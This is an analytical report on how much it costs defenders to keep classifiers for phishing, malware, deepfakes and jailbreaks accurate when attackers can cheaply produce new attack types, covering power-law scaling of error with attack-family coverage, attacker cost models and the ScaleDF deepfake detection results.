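# The cost of defending with classifiers when new attack types are cheap to make

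## How a defender's cost curve is defined and measured

A classifier is a model that labels an input or output as harmful or harmless. Email providers use classifiers against spam and phishing, antivirus companies use them against malware, and online platforms use them against deepfakes, which are images, video or speech that AI has generated or altered to pass as real. AI developers use them against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to give help it is meant to refuse. These classifiers learn from known attacks. An attack that uses a new technique may get past them, and the defender then has to pay for a repair.

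Phishing emails lure people to fake login pages, and by 2023 email filters had long checked the links in messages. That September, Microsoft's researchers noticed a rise in phishing emails that used a QR code, a square barcode that phones can read, instead of a link. Microsoft later explained that email security companies did not commonly analyse every image in every message at the time. Microsoft's customers received more malicious email for several months while the company moved its engineers onto the problem.

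Engineers first wrote filtering rules by hand, many of them within minutes, and according to Microsoft these blocked about 1.5 million QR-code emails a day. Image scanning followed, and the new system checked more than 200 million unique web addresses a week. Microsoft's *MDO QR Code Phishing Datasheet* puts the number of intercepted emails at three million a day in December 2023 and 179,000 a day by March 2024. Microsoft attributes the drop to attackers changing tactics, which is plausible, but the count would also fall if more emails were getting through. Attackers were still using QR codes in 2026. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) counted 18.7 million QR-code attacks in March 2026 and 8.3 million in June, after the company had disrupted a large phishing service. Microsoft therefore has to keep paying to run the image scanner.

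A defender's cost curve shows how much a defender must spend to reach each level of error. We need this curve to determine how fast the cost of defense grows as new attack types arrive, and whether defenders can keep up once new types become cheap to make.

### Thresholds, misses and AUC

To train a classifier, engineers collect examples, label each one harmful or harmless, and adjust the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The model gives each new item a score, and the defender blocks items that score above a chosen threshold. The miss rate is the share of attacks the classifier lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises false positives. To reduce both, the defender needs a model whose scores better separate attacks from harmless items.

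In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a standard malware classifier on a year's worth of files and tested it on files from the following twelve weeks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 94.48% of the malware. If a company scanned a million harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones (invented numbers), the classifier would catch about 945 malicious files, miss 55 and block 10,000 harmless ones, which is more than ten false alarms for every catch. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

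Researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), a single number that does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It is useful for comparing models, but it is easy to read too much into a high value. The malware classifier above has an AUC of more than 0.99 and still misses one malicious file in eighteen at a 1% false-positive rate.

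AUC helps separate two kinds of failure. Sometimes the scores rank attacks above harmless items well enough but the threshold is in the wrong place, which is easy to fix. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) reports that recalibration raised the average accuracy of an image detector called Effort from 79.35% to 89.48%. In other cases the scores themselves carry almost no information. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 existing detectors on images from 26 recent generators, mixed with an equal number of real images. Most of the detectors scored close to 50%, including Effort at 47.6%, and three missed at least 99.8% of the fakes. Average precision, which also needs no threshold, was never above 59.2%, where random guessing would get about 50%, so moving the threshold could not have made these detectors work well.

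After retraining on the new generators, a detector called AIDE caught 88.2% of the fakes, up from 0.1%, but it also wrongly flagged 13.9% of real images, up from 0.7%.

### Variants and families

An attack family, or attack type, is a group of attacks that share one underlying technique. A variant is a changed copy of an attack that keeps the same technique. For example, QR-code phishing is a family, and each reworded email within it is a variant.

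Most published counts of "new attacks" are counts of variants. The antivirus company Kaspersky found six new families of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files for ransom) and 2,938 new modifications in the first quarter of 2026 (*IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics*, 2026). In the second quarter it found four new families and 2,538 new modifications (*IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics*, 2026), which brings the half-year average to roughly 550 modifications per new family. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022), a study of a service to which people upload suspicious files, found a similar pattern, in which 62% of new samples could be matched to a family when first seen.

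Malware families also differ enormously in size. Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 families in their data. Twelve of them made up 34% of all the malicious files, while 3,124 had five files or fewer. A classifier that detects the large families well can therefore get an excellent overall score, whether or not it can detect a new one. When the same team tested their classifier on 75 families missing from its training data, its area under the precision-recall curve (a relative of AUC that gives more weight to false alarms) was 0.899, against 0.997 on the full test set. Some of that drop occurred because this measure falls when attacks are rarer. The new-family test had about 110 harmless files for every malicious one, while the full test had equal numbers.

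The boundary between attack families is partly a matter of judgement. Deepfake researchers usually count every generator as a separate type, but two generators may leave similar traces. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) describes a detector, FOX, with a mean AUC of 0.961 across 33 generators and 0.934 on the 14 released after December 2024. Those 14 are newer than the benchmark the researchers used to select the final model, which is a weaker test than being newer than all of its training data. Still, a new generator evidently doesn't always act as a new family for the detector. If researchers count each generator as a family, they will overstate how much coverage a defender needs.

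### The power law and its inversion

Coverage, written N, is the number of attack families represented in a classifier's training data. The simplest useful relation between coverage and error is a power law:

E = A · N^(−α)

Here E is the error on families that the classifier has not seen, A is the error with a single family in the training data, and α (alpha) is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast error falls as coverage grows. On a graph with logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line with slope −α. A defender usually starts from the other end, with a target error, and wants to know the coverage it requires. Solving for N gives:

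N = (A/E)^(1/α)

Halving the error therefore multiplies the required coverage by 2^(1/α), which is 2 at α = 1, 4 at α = 0.5 and 16 at α = 0.25. The table uses invented round numbers for a classifier that covers 10 families and misses 20% of attacks from unseen families.

| Target miss rate | Families needed, α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 20 | 40 | 160 |
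| 5% | 40 | 160 | 2,560 |
| 2.5% | 80 | 640 | 40,960 |
| 1% | 200 | 4,000 | 1,600,000 |

Reaching a miss rate of 1% takes a lot of work when α = 1, but it is infeasible when α = 0.25 because it would require training on 1.6 million distinct attack families, more than anyone could find.

To measure an exponent, researchers retrain the same classifier at several levels of coverage and test every version on the same unseen families. In a typical design, *D³* (2024) retrained image detectors on the output of 1, 2, 4 and 8 generators and tested them on 12 generators that no version had seen. It added the training generators in three random orders and averaged the results. Two points are enough to calculate the exponent, α = ln(E₁/E₂) / ln(N₂/N₁).

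Two measurements are not enough to estimate the exponent α reliably. Suppose the miss rate is 20% when the defender covers 10 attack families and 14% at 20 families, which gives α ≈ 0.51. If the second reading had been 13%, α would be 0.62 and the defender would need about 1,200 families to reach a 1% miss rate. If it had been 15%, α would be 0.42 and the defender would need about 13,600. A difference of two percentage points in one reading changes the forecast elevenfold, so forecasts far outside the measured range are suspect. There may also be a floor, a level of error that no amount of coverage removes because some attacks look just like harmless items. If the target miss rate is below the floor, the inverted formula still gives a number of families, but covering that many would not reach the target.

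The curve also doesn't hold for every way of adding data. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) describes a model that detects several kinds of fake image. The model's AUC on public deepfake benchmarks fell by 4.9% after its developers added about 14 million samples from the ScaleDF dataset to the 2.3 million face forgeries in its training data. ScaleDF has fakes from 102 generation methods, so the addition presumably increased the range of methods covered as well as the number of samples.

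A detector can also reach a low error with hardly any coverage of attack families. Earlier work on ScaleDF had reported a power law for deepfake detection, and *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the idea that good detection needs a huge collection of fakes. Its detector trained on 25,000 real images and 25,000 artificial fakes made by blending real ones, and it reached a mean AUC of 0.913 without any collected deepfakes. Such a method lowers the whole curve, and a defender who finds one doesn't have to collect fakes from a great many families. It works as long as new fakes share the flaw the detector looks for.

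### From coverage to money

Suppose each new family costs a fixed amount c to find, label and add. The coverage cost is then c · (A/E)^(1/α). With an invented price of $10,000 per family and α = 0.5, going from a 20% miss rate to 10% takes 30 more families and costs $300,000. Going from 10% to 5% takes another 120 and costs $1.2 million. Cheaper labelling lowers c but doesn't change the exponent. At α = 0.5, c would have to fall by three quarters to halve the error again for the same total coverage cost.

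Finding a new malware family can be slow because existing tools tend to miss it. Joyce and colleagues gathered 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged at first. Labelling also takes time. The team accepted a file as harmless only if it still looked clean at least 30 days after it first appeared. A company with its own analysts can work faster, but it has to pay their salaries.

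The compute needed for retraining depends on how the defender does it. If engineers retrain from scratch on all the data each time they add an attack family, and each family adds the same amount of data, the total training work for N families grows as 1 + 2 + … + N, or about N²/2. Doubling the number of families then roughly quadruples the cumulative compute. Adding families in batches avoids much of this extra compute, but leaves users exposed to the new attacks while the batch fills up.

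A defender pays to run the classifier on every item it checks, and usually nearly all of those items are harmless. The amount of computation needed varies widely between models. In tests by Ding and colleagues, one detector needed 694 billion operations per image, while the team's own needed 1.39 billion, about 500 times fewer. The team's detector was also more accurate after training on the same data, at 88.5% against 69.9%. The team was testing its own detector, so the results may exaggerate the accuracy gap, but a defender does not need to pay for the largest model.

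The last two items rarely appear in a security budget. Wrongly blocked users lose time, and some of them leave. Until a fix arrives, the new attack also does damage, roughly equal to the number of successful attacks per day times the loss per attack times the number of days. In the QR-code case the fix took months to arrive, so rules that an engineer can write in minutes are worth having even if a better classifier later replaces them.

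### Exponents that cannot be swapped

Researchers report scaling exponents against at least three quantities: the number of families covered, the compute used, and the number of examples of one family. The exponents can't be compared directly, even though the graphs look similar, because each one measures scaling with a different quantity.

An exponent for families covered describes how well a classifier handles techniques it has never seen, while an exponent for examples of one family describes how quickly it learns a technique once the defender has caught a few samples. In *Phantomware* (2026), researchers gave the malware classifier MalConv five samples of a new family, along with about 44,500 samples of other malware, and then tested it on the family's ten most recent samples. They did this for 57 families. The classifier caught all ten samples for 34 families and missed between one and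 nine for the other 23. An older study, *Android Malware Detection using Deep Learning on API Method Sequences* (2017), found that 10 to 20 samples of a family were enough for about 90% accuracy. These results are encouraging for a defender who already has samples of a family, but they don't measure how well a classifier detects attacks that arrive before anyone has collected a sample.

A defender can use extra compute for a larger model, longer training or more data, but it may not improve accuracy. When Ding and colleagues widened their detector and kept the same training images, it used more than four times the compute per image, and its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 84.7%.

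If compute grows as N^k, where N is the number of attack families, an exponent of α against families becomes α/k against compute. For a defender who retrains from scratch after every new family, k is about 2, so an exponent of 0.5 against families becomes 0.25 against compute. Both exponents describe the same classifier, and halving its error takes 4 times as many families, or 16 times as much compute.

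Some studies separate these quantities from the start. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), for example, separately varies the number of speech sources, the number of generators and the number of samples from each. Its own error measure combines accuracy with the error rate at the threshold where the miss and false-positive rates are equal. That also makes comparison harder, because an exponent for this measure may differ from one for the miss rate or for 1 − AUC, even with identical data.

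### When both sides spend more

A defender's cost curve describes only the defender, but attackers invest too. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the attacker's chances change when both sides invest more. They start from a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments. Increasing both investments while keeping their ratio fixed then shows which side gains.

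Garfinkel and Dafoe's main cyber example is the search for unknown software vulnerabilities. Suppose a system has *V* vulnerabilities, the attacker finds *a* of them at random, and the defender independently finds and patches *d*. On average, *a* · (*V* − *d*)/*V* of the attacker's vulnerabilities still work. With *V* = 10 and equal effort, the attacker has an average of 1.6 usable vulnerabilities when each side finds 2, 2.5 when each finds 5, 1.6 when each finds 8, and none when each finds 10. More investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

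They list four conditions that together are sufficient for the pattern. First, a defender who fully covers a point of attack must be safe there. Second, a defender with enough money must be able to cover every point. Third, lower spending must leave gaps that the attacker can exploit. Fourth, an attack that succeeds at any one point must succeed to some degree overall. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, since a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. In their model of missile defence, if both sides double their missiles, twice as many of the attacker's get through, however much the two sides already spend. A classifier with a fixed miss rate is in much the same position, because more attacks get through as the number of attempts grows.

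*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the hopeful half of the framework's result matters only if companies actually invest in defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that asking which side the balance favours is very useful, because the term can refer to the likelihood of an attack, its damage or its difficulty, and the goal is to help defence either way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question. Vague terms are less of a problem for classifiers, because one can ask more narrowly what it costs to hold the miss rate at a given level while attackers spend more.

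For a classifier, each attack family is a point of attack, and the defender covers it by adding it to the training data. Coverage gives only partial safety, as shown by the 23 malware families that MalConv still partly missed. The larger difficulty is that the vulnerability model assumes no new vulnerabilities appear during the contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win in the long run if defenders can find most of the vulnerabilities in their systems faster than new ones arrive. The defender of a classifier would similarly have to cover families faster than attackers invent them, and how hard that is depends first on what a new family costs to make.

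## What it costs attackers to produce a new attack type

Attacks have three levels of novelty: variants, recombinations and new families. A recombination puts known techniques together in a new way, often with new code.

A classifier trained on one family of attacks usually does well against variants of that family and worse against a new family. It is harder to say whether a combination of existing techniques is a variant or a new family. QR-code phishing just put an ordinary barcode in a phishing email, so attackers invented very little, yet Microsoft needed months to deal with it. Published counts of malware families make the distinction even less clear, because analysts usually group malware by shared code, so a program written from scratch can count as a new family even if all its techniques are old.

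### Variants

The 2022 study of VirusTotal showed that variants were plentiful before attackers had capable language models. AI has made them even easier to produce. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) lists four malware families that use language models to disguise their code. Two of them, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, request new disguises from Google's Gemini model, so producing another variant takes roughly one model call. Google describes much of this activity as experimental.

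*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), which draws on data from the cybercrime underground, found that AI was mainly disrupting logistics and automation, especially bot farming and the writing of scam messages. A scammer can now reword a message for almost nothing, though whether it is worth sending more depends on the profit from each one.

### Recombinations

The best-documented case is VoidLink, a malware framework whose developer accidentally left source code and planning documents on an open server. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the project probably began in late November 2025 with one developer and an AI coding assistant. By December 4, about a week later, it worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. The planning documents described a 30-week effort by three teams.

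At face value, one person built VoidLink in a week when the plan called for 90 team-weeks. However, an AI model wrote that plan, including its 30-week schedule, and nobody has measured how long a human team would need. The saving is probably still large. Even if three people could have done the work in six weeks, that would be 18 person-weeks against one. Check Point's researchers also gave the leaked specifications to a model and got code that resembled the original, which suggests the speed can be repeated. They could skip the design stage, though, and the original developer had started from a small existing codebase. VoidLink shows that a skilled developer can build a large attack tool quickly, but not that AI came up with a new technique.

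Two later cases involve live attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an attacker whose AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, not counting the initial break-in to the victim's cloud systems. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, November 2026) describes a system that turns newly released software patches into working attacks with no human involved. Google's analysts said the intrusions they studied had changed in speed and scale but not in mechanics. Neither article gives the cost in money.

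### Finding and exploiting software flaws

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A flaw that defenders don't yet know about is called a zero-day. A zero-day may get past existing defences, but it usually belongs to a known class of flaw.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This is strong evidence of a jump in skill, but the index doesn't measure the price of an exploit.

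The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and more spending would have turned up more flaws even with an older model. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives. Epoch AI therefore leaves open how much better the model is at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

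Criminals have used AI for this too. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI, based on the structure and content of the code. It did not say how long the work took. Google also reported that APT45, a state-backed group, sent thousands of prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them, a volume of work it considers impractical without AI.

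The number of zero-days that attackers used showed no clear trend before 2026. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, as SecurityWeek reported. Markovic reports 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. This increase fits the idea that exploits have become cheaper, but it covers only one month.

### New families

None of these sources estimates what it takes to develop a new technique in money, hours or model calls. The closest evidence is counts of new malware families and new vulnerability classes, which are modest. Google identified 714 new malware families in 2025, up 13% from 632 in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Some of the 714 may be new code built on old techniques, as VoidLink was. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely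 new classes of vulnerability.

*Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, argues that AI is making expert attacks in general cheap by making their hardest steps cheap. It says defenders have long relied on "attacker scarcity", meaning that few people can carry out a sophisticated attack, so most organisations never face one, and that AI removes this protection. Its main example is a code-breaking task that until recently marked the boundary between frontier models and human experts. The article gives no hours, prices or attack counts, and its central claim about cost is conditional ("If model assistance substantially lowers the per-target cost"). The argument is plausible, but it is about expert labour, and an attacker can save a lot of expert labour without inventing a new type of attack.

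The evidence shows that variants and recombinations now take little working time to produce, but the claim that new families do too has not been demonstrated. The lack of evidence doesn't settle the matter, because AI's part in a finished piece of malware is often invisible, as a later report by Check Point Research notes. Check Point learned how VoidLink was made only because its developer was careless. Attackers may also have little need for new techniques. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* found that cybercrime already relies heavily on old, ready-made tools and exploits. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, had the same five malware tools in its top ten in the first halves of both 2025 and 2026.

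Even without a new attack family, cheap recombinations are a problem for a defender if some of them get past the classifier, as QR-code phishing did. None of these reports measures how often AI-built recombinations get past classifiers, though that rate is important.

### The cost of repeating an attack

An attacker can spread the cost of developing an attack over every use of it. Fruböse and Hetzel (2026), in *The Cost of Repetition*, model this at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They replace the usual fixed cost of an attack with a function C(n), the total cost of carrying it out n times, and take its possible shapes from economics:

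- With a reusable tool, the attacker pays b once and a very small amount ε per use, so C(n) = b + ε · n.
- With learning, each doubling of the number of attacks cuts the cost of the next one by a fixed share, typically 10% to 25%.
- With constant costs, every attack costs the same, so C(n) = c · n.
- With rising costs, each attack is dearer than the last, for example because equipment runs out or the risk of getting caught grows.

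The table applies these curves to a hypothetical attack that costs about $1,000 the first time. The last row uses a simpler curve than Fruböse and Hetzel's because their formula would make the first attack free.

| How costs behave | 1 attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | Average over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable tool, $1 per use | $1,001 | $1,010 | $1,100 | $11 |
| Learning, 20% cheaper per doubling | $1,000 | $6,600 | $33,000 | $330 |
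| Constant | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Rising, each attack $100 dearer | $1,000 | $14,500 | $595,000 | $5,950 |

Repetition can also change which target an attacker prefers. A security analysis of Germany's electronic patient record put an outside attacker's chance of reading a record at 59% through the patient's own access and 24% through a healthcare provider's. An attacker who wants many records may still prefer the provider, because one doctor's practice can open about 1,300 patients' records. In one of Fruböse and Hetzel's examples, the attacker incurs two units of cost for the first 1,300 records and no further cost until record 1,301. On many of the routes through patients, the attacker incurs a cost for every record. Fruböse and Hetzel use these costs as illustrations and did not calibrate them against real attacks.

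They name detection and burnt access (a way in that stops working once defenders notice it) among the reasons that costs can rise, but their model leaves out how defenders react. For a classifier this reaction matters a great deal, because retraining can end the useful life of a technique. A simple extension takes it into account. Suppose a technique costs F to develop and works m times before the classifier covers it, and each use costs another r for everything else. The average cost per successful attack is then:

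F/m + r

Suppose a technique costs $10,000 to develop (F), works 1,000 times before the defender blocks it (m), and costs $5 per use (r). Each attack then costs $15 on average. If AI cuts the development cost by 90%, the average falls to $6. If the defender also starts blocking the technique after 100 uses instead of 1,000, that saving disappears and the average returns to $15. Even if development were free, each attack would still cost $5.

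### Targets, access and cashing out

That remaining $5 pays for finding victims, getting into their systems and turning that access into money. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* argues that when attackers automate one step, the other steps may limit how many attacks they can carry out. It quotes a security expert who sees ransomware attacks jump whenever a cheap new exploit appears, then fall back within a couple of weeks as attackers run out of vulnerable victims. Some gangs also hold back for fear of prosecution, and stolen money needs laundering. These are experts' observations, unsupported by measurements, but several of the 2026 cases are consistent with them.

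The AI-built zero-day exploit that Google found in May worked only for an attacker who already had valid login details. The criminals also made mistakes that probably interfered with its use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Markovic reports that many AI-written exploits don't work, and that current AI attack frameworks leave traces that make them easier to catch.

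Attackers can also break in without exploits. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 began with an exploit, more than with any other method. In cloud systems, only 6% did, and phone scams were the most common start. In *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant says it does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

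These limits can also loosen. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and hand the access over to others. SecurityWeek reports that the median time for that handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, and Mandiant thinks automation explains many of the fastest cases. Golden Gate Institute expects AI to have a particularly large effect once it can handle all the limiting steps of an attack. The agents Google observed in 2026 were already carrying out whole stages of live intrusions.

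AI developers get less protection from these bottlenecks than email providers or antivirus companies do. Someone who wants one harmful answer from a language model doesn't need thousands of victims or a way to launder money. They need little more than the hours it takes to find a working jailbreak.

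## Deepfake detection: error against the number of generation methods covered

Deepfake researchers can measure how error falls as detectors cover more generation methods, because they can run the attackers' tools themselves. Each generation method (a program or model that makes fakes) counts here as one attack family.

For *Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection* (2025), Wang, Cai and colleagues built ScaleDF, a dataset of more than 5.8 million real face images from 51 existing datasets, which they call domains, and more than 8.8 million fakes from 102 methods. The methods include swapping one person's face for another's, transferring expressions, editing features such as hair or age, making a face appear to speak, and generating a whole face from scratch. The team kept 14 methods and five domains for testing, leaving 88 methods and 46 domains for training.

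### How error falls with coverage

The team chose 11, 16, 22, 32, 45 or 64 of the 88 methods at random, then trained a detector on the fakes from those methods and all the real training images. They repeated this ten times for each number of methods. They tested each detector on ScaleDF's own test set and six public benchmarks released between 2019 and 2024. The table gives the error, 1 − AUC, averaged over the seven test sets.

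| Methods covered | Average error | Best draw | Worst draw | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.240 | 0.194 | 0.277 | 0.251 |
| 16 | 0.228 | 0.185 | 0.269 | 0.218 |
| 22 | 0.198 | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| 32 | 0.171 | 0.150 | 0.186 | 0.168 |
| 45 | 0.149 | 0.131 | 0.169 | 0.148 |
| 64 | 0.127 | 0.118 | 0.143 | 0.130 |
| 88 (all) | 0.114 | – | – | 0.115 |

The last column comes from the power law that the team fitted to the averages:

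1 − AUC = 0.618 · N^(−0.375)

The fit explains 98.96% of the variance, but a curve with two free parameters will usually fit a handful of smoothly falling averages well. Results for individual sets of methods vary much more than the averages. The best set of 11 methods had a slightly lower error than the average set of 22, so a defender who knows which families to collect can get by with fewer.

Halving the error takes about 6.3 times as many methods (2^(1/0.375)). A defender who already covers 88 would have to find roughly 470 more.

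The team ran the same experiment on the real images, drawing between 5 and 32 of the 46 domains while keeping all the fakes. The fitted law was:

1 − AUC = 0.729 · N^(−0.476)

Here N is the number of domains, and halving the error takes about 4.3 times as many. This helps defenders because they can collect real photographs without waiting for an attack. But the results varied more between draws: with 16 domains, the AUC ranged from 0.676 to 0.856 depending on which ones the team drew.

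Wang and colleagues varied the number of methods and the number of domains separately, so their experiments don't show how the gains from each combine. If the gains multiplied, a defender could halve the error with about 2.3 times as many of each.

### The same detectors measured by equal error rate

A defender has to choose a threshold, and AUC makes progress look faster than it is at any single threshold. Wang and colleagues also report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false positive rate. It was 18.4% with all 88 methods, so the detector missed about one fake in five and wrongly flagged the same share of real images. The exponent for this measure was only 0.244 for methods and 0.316 for domains. At 0.244, halving the error takes 17 times as many methods, compared with 6.3 times as many when error is measured by AUC.

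Most of this gap is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a detector's scores for real and fake images follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres lie d standard deviations apart. Then:

1 − AUC = Φ(−d/√2) and equal error rate = Φ(−d/2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Moving the curves from d = 1 to d = 2 cuts 1 − AUC by a factor of three, from 0.240 to 0.079, but the same improvement in the detector cuts the equal error rate only by about half, from 31% to 16%.

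Under the same assumption, the detector trained on all 88 methods would miss roughly two thirds of the fakes at a false-positive rate of 1%, averaged over the seven test sets. An online platform that checks millions of mostly genuine images could hardly accept a higher false-positive rate, so a detector with an AUC of 0.886 is far from usable as a filter.

### Forecasts beyond 88 methods

Wang and colleagues estimate that an AUC of 0.95 may require about 700 methods or 300 real domains. Their published parameters give a different answer for methods:

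N = (0.618/0.05)^(1/0.375) ≈ 820

Rounding the parameters to three decimals accounts for only about ten methods in either direction. The formula would give 700 methods if the exponent were 0.384 instead of 0.375, so a difference of 0.009 moves the forecast by more than 100 methods, more than the whole training set contains.

The ten repetitions at each level matter because the estimate depends heavily on which methods are drawn. If the team had trained only one detector per level, they might have drawn the best set of 11 methods and the worst set of 64, and a line through those two results would put the requirement at about 28,000 methods. With the worst set of 11 and the best set of 64, the requirement would be about 380.

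Averaging over the seven test sets hides a further problem. The next table gives a separate exponent for each test set, calculated from the team's results with the two-point formula. These exponents are not in the paper, and they are rough because each is calculated from two averages.

| Test set | Error with 11 methods | Error with 64 methods | Exponent | Increase in methods that halves the error |
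|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeryNet | 0.263 | 0.188 | 0.19 | 37 times |
| DeepFakeDetection | 0.332 | 0.229 | 0.21 | 27 times |
| WildDeepfake | 0.307 | 0.194 | 0.26 | 14 times |
| Celeb-DF V2 | 0.225 | 0.101 | 0.46 | 4.6 times |
| DeepFakeFace | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.62 | 3.1 times |
| ScaleDF test set | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.65 | 2.9 times |
| DF40 | 0.080 | 0.023 | 0.72 | 2.6 times |

The exponent of 0.375 averages over very different cases. On ScaleDF's own test set, error falls quickly with coverage, even though the team chose generation methods that were not adapted from those in the training data. But the team made and processed those fakes with the same pipeline as the training data, which makes them easier to catch. The older benchmarks add other difficulties, such as unfamiliar image compression and face cropping. ForgeryNet contains heavily distorted images, and covering more generation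 methods does little to help with distortion. A deployed detector faces new methods and new conditions together, so the average is probably a fairer guide for a defender than the 0.65.

An average of power laws with different exponents is not a power law. As coverage grows, error on the easy test sets approaches zero, so the hard ones contribute a growing share of the average error and the average falls more slowly. If error on each test set kept falling at its own exponent, reaching an average AUC of 0.95 would take about 1,500 methods, roughly twice the published estimate.

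Even 700 methods may be out of reach for now. Wang and colleagues tried to include as many as possible and ended up with 102. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Generating the fakes took about 20,000 hours on A100 graphics processors (GPUs), or some 200 hours per method, and training a detector took about 160 hours. At an invented price of $2 per GPU-hour, the fakes from another 730 methods would cost about $290,000. Paying engineers to find those methods and get each one to run would probably cost far more.

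### More images from the same methods

Adding methods usually also adds images, so the extra data could explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues checked this by keeping all 88 methods but training on a random tenth of the fakes. Cutting the images this way reduced the AUC far less than cutting the methods did: it fell from 0.886 to 0.876, compared with an average of 0.760 when training used only 11 of the 88 methods.

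The team then varied the total number of images, real and fake together, and fitted a third law:

1 − AUC = 0.112 + 21,000 · (N + 134,000)^(−0.915)

In this formula, N is the number of images. As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving 0.112 as the error that would remain after training on unlimited images from the same 88 methods and 46 domains. The measured error with all 14 million images was 0.114, so more images from these sources would reduce it by at most 0.002.

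Adding training images helps more when a defender has few of them. A detector trained on 14,000 images performed at chance level, and one trained on 1.4 million reached an AUC of 0.845. Returns diminish sharply above about 10 million images. The team expects the error floor to fall as researchers add methods and domains, which would make larger datasets useful again.

The gains from a larger model were similarly limited. Increasing the detector from 86 million to 303 million parameters raised the AUC from 0.886 to 0.900, but doubling the size from there brought no further gain. On the fitted curve, covering about 40% more generation methods would give the same improvement as the first increase in size. Training on deliberately compressed and distorted copies of the images helped much more, since the AUC was only 0.818 without them. If the same curve applied, a defender would need about 3.5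 times as many methods to make up that difference.

### Methods unlike the rest

The power law applies to methods picked at random and doesn't account for differences between them. Those differences mattered when Wang and colleagues removed FaceForensics++, a widely used 2019 dataset that supplies four of the 88 methods and one of the 46 domains. The two power laws predict that a loss of that size would raise the average error by about 0.003, but it rose by 0.017, more than five times as much.

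Nearly all the decline in performance was on older benchmarks. On Celeb-DF V2, the AUC fell from 0.915 to 0.868, so the error (1 − AUC) rose by more than half. The AUC barely changed on DF40, DeepFakeFace and ScaleDF's test set, which are newer. Training on dozens of modern methods had not enabled the detector to recognise the older kind of fake.

The team infers that such a detector may also fail on completely different methods that appear in future. They call for better algorithms as well as more data, and warn that the exponents depend on their model, dataset and training procedure. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) similarly finds that training on many generators is essential for detecting AI-generated images in general, but leaves open whether future generators built on new techniques will produce any detectable traces.

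This is a serious limitation for a defender because attackers have every reason to prefer a method that current detectors miss, rather than choosing one at random. The exponent of 0.375 is therefore probably optimistic against an attacker who tests fakes on the detector first. It is more realistic when attackers use whichever popular tool is available.

### Speech and text

Speech researchers have also found that variety helps more than volume. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* describes experiments with 16 speech generators, up to 40,000 fake samples from each, and ten test sets. The researchers repeated each condition three times with different generators. The best overall result came from using 2,500 samples from each of the 16 generators, a total of 40,000 fakes, which is the same number as a full set from a single generator.

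They also varied the number of speech sources, the datasets of real recordings from which they made the fakes. Eight sources with an eighth of the data worked better than one source with all of it. The combined error measure fell as a power law in both cases.

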